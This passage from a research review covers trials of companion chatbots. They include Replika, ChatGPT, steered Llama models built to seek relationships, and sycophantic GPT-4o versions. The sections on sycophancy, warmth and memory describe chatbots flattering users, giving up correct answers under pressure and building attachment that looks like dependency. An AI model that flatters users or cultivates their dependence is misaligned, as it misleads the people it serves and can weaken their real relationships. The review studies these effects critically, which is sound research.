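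Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to go back to whichever kind of partner they have just had. Their counts suggest that most of the change came from the human conversations. About 68% of the AI group had wanted an AI beforehand, so their preferences barely changed. In the human group, the share who wanted an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is rough because the questions before and after were worded slightly differently, but it suggests that five minutes with a sympathetic stranger can make people more likely to choose a human next time.

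### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton University, ran a smaller trial that included a group without AI. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week. The final analysis covers the 155 people who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. Attrition is less of a worry than in the larger trial, because only 12 people left the Replika group and 16 left the games group.

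The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in their scores on a social health questionnaire, which covers relationships, activities and sense of support. They also gave similar answers when asked how the daily task had affected their relationships. But the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD. That is twice the difference that the larger trial's comparison of text and voice had the same chance of detecting.

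The groups did differ at first in their desire for company, support or someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Replika group averaged 1.95 after a week, compared with 1.46 for the games group. The gap was similar after two weeks but had gone by day 21, so a two-week trial would have shown an effect that did not last through the third week.

It is unclear whether the temporary rise was good or bad. The questions are about what people "want or need" right now, so a high score could mean a healthy interest in others or a lack of company. The rise could also be due to chance. The researchers compared five measures at three or four points each, and 18 such comparisons produce about one false positive on average at the usual significance threshold.

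People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, and those who had wanted company at the start were more likely to see it that way. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be how chatbots affect people's social lives, and they call it a possible cause for concern. But the people who found Replika most humanlike mostly described its effects as helpful, and their social health scores were no different from anyone else's. Nobody assigned participants to see the chatbot as humanlike, so seeing it that way may not have caused the larger effects.

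Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, while 62% of the games group had kept playing. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than the games for people who hadn't sought out a companion, but this is weak evidence about people who download Replika because they are lonely.

### Access through joint authorship

The same 11 people, seven from MIT and four from OpenAI, wrote both March 2025 papers. The MIT researchers are listed first on the trial paper, and the OpenAI researchers are listed first on the platform paper, where they are the "primary" authors and the MIT researchers are contributors.

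| Study | Chatbot | Conversation records | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT accounts set up for the trial | OpenAI removed personal details, then gave the records to MIT | 7 MIT, 4 OpenAI |
| Phang and colleagues, platform study | ChatGPT as the public used it | OpenAI's logs, read only by classifiers | 4 OpenAI, 7 MIT |
| Shi and colleagues, 28-day trial | The same accounts as in the first trial | OpenAI provided access | 5 from universities, none from OpenAI |
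| Guingrich and Graziano | The public version of Replika | Participants were asked for them at the end | 2 Princeton |

Princeton and the US National Science Foundation funded Guingrich and Graziano's work. It is unclear who funded the trial with OpenAI. Participant payments alone, at $100 for each of 981 people, would come to about $98,000.

Working with OpenAI let the MIT researchers change the chatbot's instructions, switch off its voice and estimate each person's use from the message records. Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton, had to study Replika without changing it and rely on screenshots, but they needed nobody's permission to use a public app. Joint work requires the company's consent, and the company can decline the next proposal. Companies also run research programmes for outsiders, but joint authorship gave the MIT team unusually direct control over the product.

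Four of the researchers on a paper about ChatGPT's possible harms worked for OpenAI, the company that sells it, which is an obvious source of concern. As safeguards, an outside ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers published their main questions and planned analyses before it began. The two main questions concerned voice and topic, though, so they did not cover the much-discussed finding about heavy use. The results were unflattering to OpenAI, which is evidence against the company having suppressed bad news in this case, but they can't rule out a subtler bias in which questions a company agrees to study.

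Other researchers can't repeat the platform analysis because they don't have the logs. But the trial participants had consented to the use of their conversations, and Shi and colleagues, who include two of the original MIT authors, used those conversations in a paper with no author from OpenAI. They also released their processed data, without the messages. Researchers can study a chatbot's behaviour over a similar period without OpenAI as a partner, as the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute did in a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI.

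## Four weeks compared with one conversation: the trial of relationship-seeking AI

A trial from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute tested what studies of a single conversation miss by having one group of UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks and another group talk to it once (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). In both groups, the trial varied how hard the chatbot tried to form a bond. The warm versions joked, displayed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and took a personal interest in the user, while the cold versions were formal and impersonal.

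### How a steering vector works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer before it produces the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Researchers add it to the activations at one layer while the model is running, which changes the model's behaviour without retraining it:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

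The multiplier λ (lambda) sets the direction and strength of the push. Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and 5, and the vector was (1, −2). With λ = 0.5 the activations become 2.5 and 4, with λ = −0.5 they become 1.5 and 6, and with λ = 0 they stay the same.

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model with open weights, so anyone can download it and alter its internal workings. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. Training adjusted the vector so that adding it made the warm reply more likely relative to the cold one, and subtracting it did the reverse. The method comes from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). The trial used five settings: −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1 (warmest).

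Kirk and colleagues tested five evenly spaced settings of λ, which let them fit a dose-response curve, as pharmacologists do when they give groups of patients different amounts of a drug. A trial with only a warm and a cold chatbot can show which one people prefer, but not whether the preference levels off or reverses. The researchers included terms in λ, λ² and λ³ so the curves could bend. In an invented example, a rating equals 60 + 6λ − 3λ² − 4λ³. It is 55 at λ = −1, 60 at 0 and 61.75 at 0.5, then falls to 59 at +1. Someone who compared only the two extremes would conclude that more warmth is better and miss the decline after 0.5.

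Before the main studies, 297 people rated or talked to versions of the model at different multiplier settings. Perceived relationship-seeking rose almost linearly with the multiplier, and the replies stayed about equally coherent within the range used in the trial.

Researchers could instead write an instruction such as "be slightly warm". Kirk and colleagues compared the two approaches by having an AI model score replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Each step up in steering raised Llama's score by 2.39 points, while each step up in written instructions raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.83 and GPT-4o's by 0.78. Prompting therefore also produced a graded response, but with smaller increases. Because the steered and prompted models were different, the gap may not be due to the method alone.

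Another advantage of steering is that participants can't easily undo it. When simulated users asked a prompted model to act more like a tool, its score dropped by about four points, which erased most of the treatment. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25. But this test used settings of ±1.5, outside the range that participants experienced, so the milder versions may have been easier to override. The unsteered version (λ = 0) was about as easy to override as the prompted models, so the main comparisons are between the two warm settings and the two cold ones.

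Other groups report mixed results with steering vectors. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared prompts with vectors on four models. Prompts were the most effective way to make a model express an emotion but gave limited control over its intensity, while vectors gave finer control but slightly lowered quality. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human raters saw five emotions, but not surprise, grow stronger as steering increased. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found that personality vectors reliably changed a Llama model's answers to multiple-choice questions but had limited influence on free-form text, and that information in the prompt easily overrode them. They derived their vectors by a simpler statistical method and added them at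 a single position in the text. Each steering vector therefore needs its own check with human raters, like the one Kirk and colleagues ran, before anyone relies on it in a trial.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth, raising the model's score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some of the effects the trial attributes to relationship-seeking may therefore come from flattery, which other researchers have varied separately.

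### The two studies

Both studies ran between April and June 2025 and recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the four-week study, 2,028 people signed up and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday, up to 20 times, and filled in a longer survey on Fridays. Besides the level of warmth, chance decided two other things:

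- Topic: half chose from 25 emotional and personal subjects, such as health or relationships. The others chose from 25 questions of UK policy, on which the chatbot argued in favour of the proposal.
- Memory: half had a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations and instructions to use them. For the others, every conversation started afresh.

The single-conversation study used the same variations. Its 1,506 participants each had one session of 30 to 40 minutes. About a month later, 1,303 of them answered another survey; they had no contact with the study's chatbot in between.

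Of the people who began the four-week study, 91% reached the final survey, and this share hardly differed between the assigned groups. Selective attrition is therefore much less of a concern than in the trial with OpenAI. Kirk and colleagues also published their main questions and planned analyses in advance.

### What changed with repeated use

After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A company that compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated the lasting difference in appeal nearly threefold. Training on short-term approval relies on early ratings like these.

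Participants rated the warm versions 0.17 points less engaging with each session, while their ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these trends reduced the warm versions' lead by about 7 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging, although those versions made no effort to befriend them. Participants found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout.

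This is the trial's strongest evidence about change over time, because the researchers assigned the versions at random and followed the same people from the first session to the last. Demand effects are also less of a concern because everyone had a chatbot.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This rating averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. It also rose by about 2 points a week across the whole study, and somewhat faster with warmer versions. But people felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks passed, especially with the warmer versions.

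Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, which makes it harder to interpret. In the first three weeks, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but in the fourth it meant the conversations were over for good. A person whose attachment had not changed since the second week might well report more sadness at a permanent ending. It is harder to explain this way why distress rose faster with warm versions, since everyone's conversations ended, but the difference could still come from a stronger reaction to the ending rather than a bond that had grown steadily.

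At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time and didn't change their pay. In the four-week study 44% chose to say goodbye, compared with 28% after a single conversation. This measures behaviour, not just survey answers, but people can have several reasons for saying goodbye. The warm versions as a whole did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues suspect these people were curious how it would respond. About 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version came away feeling worse about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

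The table compares the results after one conversation with those after four weeks. Except for goodbyes, each figure is the average for the warm versions minus the average for the cold ones, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | One conversation | Four weeks | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is | 11 | 4 | The same people, first and twentieth sessions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 0.6 (not significant) | 5.8 | Two separate studies |
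| Belief that AI really is conscious | 0.6 (not significant) | 4.9 | Two separate studies |
| Share who said goodbye, all versions | 28% | 44% | Two separate studies |

Most participants still doubted that AI was conscious, but four weeks with a warm version made them less sure. The four weeks had a larger effect, of 11 points, on how conscious AI *seemed* to them. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so participants had apparently extended their impression of one chatbot to the others.

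The trial gives weaker evidence that only repeated use has this effect. The four-week group answered the questions about consciousness on the last day of their conversations, while the single-conversation group answered about a month after theirs. If one conversation raised belief by five points and the effect faded within a fortnight, the results would look the same. The same objection applies to intentions to seek companionship, but not to the goodbyes, which both groups chose immediately after their last conversation. To separate the effect of repeated use from that of the delay, the researchers would have needed to ask the four-week group again a month later, or the single-conversation group on the day of their conversation.

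Participants also weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. People who agree to 20 sessions may be keener on chatbots, or more conscientious, than people who agree to one, and either trait could make them more likely to say goodbye. Kirk and colleagues accept that comparisons between the studies can't establish cause, but they point out that both groups came from the same pool and that the higher goodbye rate fits the rise in distress within the four-week study. Warmth was randomly assigned within each study, so the comparison between warm and cold versions is sound in both. It is uncertain why a difference appeared in one study and not the other.

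By the first Friday, people with warm versions of the chatbot already saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool. The gap averaged 14 points, one of the largest in the trial, and stayed about the same for the rest of the month.

### Moderate warmth had the strongest effects

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower with the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Someone who would have enjoyed a friendly chatbot may be put off by one that claims to have had a childhood. The trial tested only five settings, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5.

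The researchers also scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a Llama model steered at about λ = 0.27, near the setting with the strongest effects. However, an AI model assigned these scores from single replies to test prompts, and two models with the same score may differ in ways that matter over a month. The sample also predates the current generation of models.

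### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. People usually want what they like, but someone who has smoked for twenty years may still crave cigarettes while getting little pleasure from them.

The researchers measured liking by combining daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting by weekly separation distress. They estimated each participant's trend in both measures and sorted people into four groups by whether each trend went up or down.

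| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.4% of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. That label is stronger than the measure supports, because the classification depends only on the direction of each trend. A participant counts even if her liking falls by only half a point over the month and her sadness rises by only one.

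Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of participants (0.682 × 0.425) would have shown both. The actual share was 23.4%, which is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The 23.4% therefore can't be taken as the share of people in whom a special process made wanting rise while liking fell.

Comparing the assigned groups is more informative, since any looseness in the classification affects warm and cold versions alike. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to have the bad outcome, and it is calculated as

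1 / (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For warm versions compared with cold ones, the number is 20 and the odds ratio is 1.32. Together these figures imply that about 26% of people with warm versions showed the pattern, compared with about 21% of people with cold ones. Those percentages give odds of 0.26/0.74 (0.35) and 0.21/0.79 (0.27), a ratio of about 1.32, and a risk difference of 0.05, which gives 1/0.05 = 20. So of every 26 people who showed the pattern with a warm version, about 21 would have shown it with a cold one too.

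The number is 28 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It is 12 for a warm chatbot and emotional topics compared with a cold chatbot and political topics, which corresponds to about 26% versus 18%.

These numbers are less precise than they look. With roughly 800 people on each side, the margin of error around a difference of 5 percentage points is about 4 points either way, so the true number needed to harm could plausibly be as low as 11 or well above 100. Kirk and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which check only for an increase in risk. That is defensible when theory predicts the direction, but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-values (the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance alone). The results for warmth (0.012 becomes 0.024) and for both factors together (0.004 becomes 0.008) would remain significant, but the result for emotional topics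 (0.037 becomes 0.074) would not. They present this part of the analysis as exploratory and add that a measure based on the size of the trends, as well as their direction, also separated the groups.

A more basic doubt is whether sadness at an ending measures wanting. People feel sad when a holiday ends or a colleague leaves, without craving either. Addiction researchers usually look at what people do to get more of something, but participants in this trial could not have extra conversations. They were also losing paid work, which might have made them sad, although that would affect all the groups. The best answer to this doubt is that several measures agree. People who said goodbye reported far more distress than those who did not (65.6 against 35.9), and those with warm versions expected to seek more AI companionship in future.

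That last measure covers only what participants intended to do. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk given on the day the paper came out, Gausen, a colleague of Kirk's at the UK AI Security Institute, said that people "actually sought more AI companionship" as they enjoyed it less, but the trial did not measure whether they did. Guingrich and Graziano did check later use in their follow-up survey, and most of the Replika users who answered had stopped using it.

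### No benefit to wellbeing, and little effect of memory

People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one, by about 3 points out of 100, and this advantage shrank over later sessions. Participants also answered questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing at the start and end of the month, which Kirk and colleagues combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Neither score showed a detectable difference between the warm and cold versions. The difference was −0.02 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 SD for social health (−0.04 to 0.13).

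These null results are more informative than those of the earlier, smaller trials because the intervals exclude even an effect of 0.15 SD. But they concern only averages, and only the effect of warmth. Everybody in the four-week study used a chatbot, so the results don't show the effect of using one at all.

The topic mattered more. People who spent the month discussing personal problems ended it with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.09 SD. To find out whether the personal conversations did harm or the political ones did good, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot once. The political group was 0.16 SD better off and the emotional group no different, so the researchers suggest that emotional conversations made people miss a benefit but did not hurt them directly. Again, though, people were not randomly assigned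 to the two studies. It would also be surprising if discussing policy with a chatbot improved mental health. Thinking about their troubles every day may have made people more aware of them when they filled in the questionnaire. The chatbot was a general-purpose model, so the result is little evidence about chatbots built for therapy.

Memory had almost no effect. It did not make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful, or change participants' emotional or social health, but it did make people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and AI as somewhat more conscious (4.5 points). Of the participants whose chatbot had memory, 84% thought it was personalised, compared with 33% of the others. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being remembered, because people rated warm versions as more personalised whether or not those versions had memory. The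 chatbot's memory consisted of summaries of five- to ten-minute conversations, so it had much less to remember than a commercial chatbot would after a year. A shorter experiment on memory and sycophancy did find an effect.

### Who responded most

People who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress than those who rarely or never used it, and their intention to seek AI companionship was 20 points higher. Lonelier and more isolated participants found the chatbot less engaging but were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe groups like these as more susceptible.

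The researchers checked whether any group reacted more strongly to the combination of a warm chatbot and emotional topics. None of the 104 tests was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Heavy users gave higher ratings whichever version they had, which may only mean that people who like AI use it more and rate it more highly. The researchers found no group for whom warmth in particular was riskier, but even a study of 2,000 people has limited power to find one.

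### An older model and paid participants

Llama-3.1-70B came out in 2024, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it was far smaller than the leading models even at the time of the trial. They had to use an open-weight model because steering requires access to the activations. This access also let them set the dose without a company's permission. A more capable chatbot might hold people's interest for longer, or it might be useful enough that warmth mattered less. First impressions will probably fade with newer models too, since they also faded in earlier studies with much simpler chatbots, but the exact numbers may differ.

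The participants were also unlike most users of AI companions. They were paid to return every day, and two thirds had not used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Kirk and colleagues note that the cold versions, which people came to like more, might not have kept users who were free to leave. Without payment, a person who found such a chatbot dull on the first day would probably not have come back for the remaining 19 days.

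A smaller study offers some evidence that an unfamiliar research chatbot can stand in for the AI companion a person already uses. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. About a quarter dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones who liked the new chatbot. If the finding holds, a trial with an unfamiliar chatbot needs at least several weeks before people respond to it as they do to their own companions.

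Kirk and colleagues also collected data on persuasion. Every week, participants talked with the chatbot about a moral dilemma, whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether to stay in the study. The researchers kept those results for a separate paper. The conversations about staying may also have affected the attachment measures, since they could remind people each week that the chatbot would soon be gone.

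## Three weeks with a flattering chatbot, five days with one that remembers

The four-week trial could not fully separate warmth from flattery. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied flattery but gave every version of the chatbot the same instructions about tone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) varied what the chatbot knew about the user.

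### Making a chatbot flatter or argue

Ibrahim and colleagues built three versions of a November 2024 release of GPT-4o, which predates the update OpenAI withdrew. The sycophantic version had a system prompt telling it to agree with users and support their views. The neutral version needed two steps because language models tend to flatter without being asked. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instructions about taking sides, and a second AI step then removed any validating language. The challenging version used the neutral prompt plus a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

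Suppose a man wants to skip his brother's wedding after a quarrel. The sycophantic chatbot might tell him he is right to protect himself, the neutral one might list what he would gain and lose, and the challenging one might ask whether he would accept the same excuse from his brother.

The researchers checked the versions by running benchmark tests before the study, having an AI model judge a sample of the real conversations, and asking participants how much their chatbot had validated or challenged them.

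The neutral version matters because comparing a flattering chatbot with a critical one can't show which of them changed people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had this difficulty. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After one conversation, the sycophantic group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In a companion experiment with written scenarios, the non-sycophantic reply sided with people who thought the user was in the wrong, so part of that experiment's effect may come from criticism. When Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality in 1,099 people, flattery neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced perspective-taking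 after one conversation. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the two teams asked different questions.

### Three weeks of advice

For the longitudinal trial, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,400 US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and 1,364 of them took part. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the three chatbots or to a group without AI. They asked the chatbot groups to have 12 conversations, four a week, on personal topics such as relationships, careers and habits. Each conversation ran for 7 to 20 turns, and the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

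Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still favoured people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic version than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic version were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, but did not spend detectably less time with others.

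Cohen's *d* is the usual name for a difference between two averages measured in SDs. The gap in satisfaction is 0.19 points. If the SD is 0.95 points, then

*d* = 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.20

Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group would then be less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group.

The value of *d* depends on which SD the difference is divided by. Versions of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper give *d* as 0.19 or 0.33 for the advice gap, and as 0.20 or 0.26 for satisfaction. When a study measures the same people several times, researchers can divide by the SD of all the scores, or by the SD of the variation left after the statistical model accounts for each person's usual level. The second SD is smaller, so it produces a larger *d* from the same difference in points. That may explain the discrepancy, and the lower figures are safer to compare with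 other trials.

Ibrahim and colleagues think flattery from a machine makes time with friends less satisfying by raising the standard people judge their friends against. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was 0.13. In a statistical analysis, this narrowing accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. The researchers randomly assigned the flattery but not the feeling of being understood, so it is uncertain whether that feeling changed before satisfaction did. Someone who has had a disappointing week with friends may well rate them as less understanding afterwards.

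Satisfaction was also exploratory, although the researchers had listed it in advance. Their three main before-and-after outcomes were how well people felt others understood them, their intellectual humility, and whether they rated themselves above the average person. None of these differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups.

### What the group without AI adds

The fourth group only answered surveys at the start and end. Comparing it with the chatbot groups shows the combined effect of discussing one's problems a dozen times, being paid to think about them, and receiving a particular style of reply. Comparing the sycophantic and neutral groups isolates the effect of the reply style.

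The group without AI is a useful check on the three before-and-after outcomes, which might have changed anyway. It is much less useful for the two headline results, which came from surveys given during the three weeks. This group did not take those surveys, and its members had no assigned chatbot to compare with their friends. The trial can show that people with a flattering chatbot were less satisfied than people with a neutral one, but not whether the neutral chatbot itself raised satisfaction, lowered it or had no effect.

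Attrition is another weakness of this comparison. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of people did not finish all 12 sessions, while 10% of the group without AI missed a survey. If the 1,400 recruits were split evenly, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, however, since a person could miss a session and still complete the last survey. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in attrition across conditions, but the statistics they give fit a test of the three chatbot groups alone. The comparison between the sycophantic and neutral versions does not have this problem.

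### What one conversation already shows

In one of the paper's shorter studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. They then imagined talking about it with a friend, partner or relative they would normally confide in. Those who had been flattered expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (*d* = 0.27).

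In another single-conversation study, with 391 people, the sycophantic version gave more emotional support (*d* = 0.54) and more recognition of people's strengths (*d* = 0.73), but no more useful information. These are the largest effects of flattery in the paper, and a test on the day of release could detect them.

A single session could not have revealed the fall in satisfaction with real social contact, because participants would have had no time to see anyone during it. The advice gap supports the use of long trials less clearly. It narrowed early and stayed narrower for the rest of the three weeks, so the later surveys mainly showed that the effect lasted, not that it grew.

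Over the three weeks, people felt slightly more understood by the AI in both the neutral and sycophantic groups, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. In the four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, people felt less understood over time, especially by the warmer versions. The trials used different models, topics and questions, so there are several possible explanations, one of which is that agreement keeps its appeal longer than displays of emotion. No trial has yet varied both.

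### Most people chose the flatterer

In the paper's last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

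A company that used this choice as its release test would ship the version that left people less satisfied with their friends. The test would correctly measure which chatbot people enjoyed for three turns, but not how it affected them over the following three weeks. Letting users pick a style wouldn't solve the problem either, because many would pick flattery, although 45.4% chose one of the other two versions.

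In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found another limit to approval ratings. They used system prompts to make four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one left at its default, and two told to flatter mildly or strongly. On a factual test in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

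Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. Participants rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the default did not differ significantly from those of either flattering version, so the ratings did not reflect the large difference in reliability. However, the policy questions had no correct answers, and the prompts changed the chatbot's manner as well as its accuracy. People may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed, and they might have rated a more tactful one higher.

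Users may also have trouble telling when a chatbot is flattering them. According to United Nations University's *the echo chamber in your pocket*, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective.

### Five days with a chatbot that knows you

Akbulut and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, studied personalisation, in which a chatbot adapts its replies to what it knows about the user. All participants filled in a long intake survey about their personality, values, work and recent life events. Chance then assigned them to one of three conditions:

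- **No personal information:** the chatbot started afresh each day.
- **Memory:** the chatbot received a running summary of the person's earlier sessions.
- **Survey:** from the first day, the chatbot received a summary of the person's intake answers.

Participants talked to the chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Each day had a set topic about relationships, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. About 10% of the 1,107 people who completed the first session dropped out, at similar rates in each condition. The analysis covers 992 people who finished.

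Participants in the memory and survey groups noticed the personalisation, giving clearly higher ratings than the group without it when asked whether the chatbot knew them and tailored its replies. But they did not feel closer to the chatbot, describe their conversations as more intimate, or find it more competent or useful.

All of these ratings rose over the five days in every group. Closeness, for example, rose by 0.15 steps per session, or 0.6 steps from the first session to the fifth, on a scale of seven pictures showing the self and the AI. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure, rather than personalisation, drove most of the changes.

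They report the rise in closeness as *d* = 0.19 per session, calculated using their model's residual SD (about 0.8 steps). People's average scores varied much more, with an SD of about 1.7 steps, judging by the published standard errors. Measured against that spread, the whole five-day rise is about 0.35 SD, whereas adding up the published *d* would give 0.76.

The evidence for exposure is also weaker than the evidence about personalisation, because the researchers randomly assigned personalisation but gave everybody five sessions. Nobody answered the same questions without using the chatbot. The topic also changed daily, which could have affected the ratings, since planning a difficult conversation may feel more useful than listing the qualities of a good relationship. The trial shows that ratings rose with use and that personalisation had little effect on the rise. A group that had only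 one session and answered the questions again on day five would be a better test of exposure.

The null results are also limited, because the study could have missed effects smaller than a *d* of 0.30. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect of that size, but ended up with about 330.

### Where personalisation did make a difference

The table lists the main exceptions. Each figure is a difference from the group whose chatbot had no personal information.

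| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Would act on the AI's advice, after day 1 (7-point scale) | 0.34 lower | 0.39 lower |
| Growth in personal details shared, per session | 0.10 faster | No clear difference |
| Plausible AI suggestions accepted in a creativity task (out of 10) | 0.48 more | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking an expert for advice, relative to asking the chatbot (7-point scale) | No clear difference | 0.30 higher |
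| Belief that seeking advice from AI is acceptable | 0.22 lower | 0.15 lower |
| Belief that seeking emotional care from AI is acceptable | 0.18 lower | No clear difference |

Only the result about experts was among the study's preregistered outcomes and remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The others are exploratory, and with so many outcomes, some may be due to chance.

The first row can't show an effect of memory, because there was nothing to remember on day one. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to tailor replies, which the third chatbot lacked. Those instructions may have made the advice less appealing from the start. Willingness to follow the advice then rose faster in the survey group than in the group without personalisation, which narrowed the gap, so a one-day test would have overstated the survey group's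 disadvantage.

People in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while the survey group's comfort with friends and experts held steady. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so a poorer substitute for a friend. This is a guess, and the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the drop.

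Memory's effect on disclosure has more support from other studies. By an AI's count, the rate at which people shared personal details grew faster in the memory group, although that group did not describe its conversations as deeper. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated users. Memory made no difference in the first session or in the opening turn of later ones, but the simulated users revealed more once the chatbot had mentioned something it remembered. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), people who felt that an AI remembered them tended to disclose more in the next session. This is a correlation, and people who already felt close to the AI were also more likely to think it remembered them.

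Memory may also make a chatbot more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) gave models two weeks of real conversation history from 38 users. Profiles built from these histories produced the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If this holds in ordinary use, a chatbot that remembers its users would also tend to flatter them more. Ibrahim and colleagues could not test this combination because their chatbot forgot everything between sessions, and Akbulut and colleagues did not vary sycophancy.

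### Do effects this small matter?

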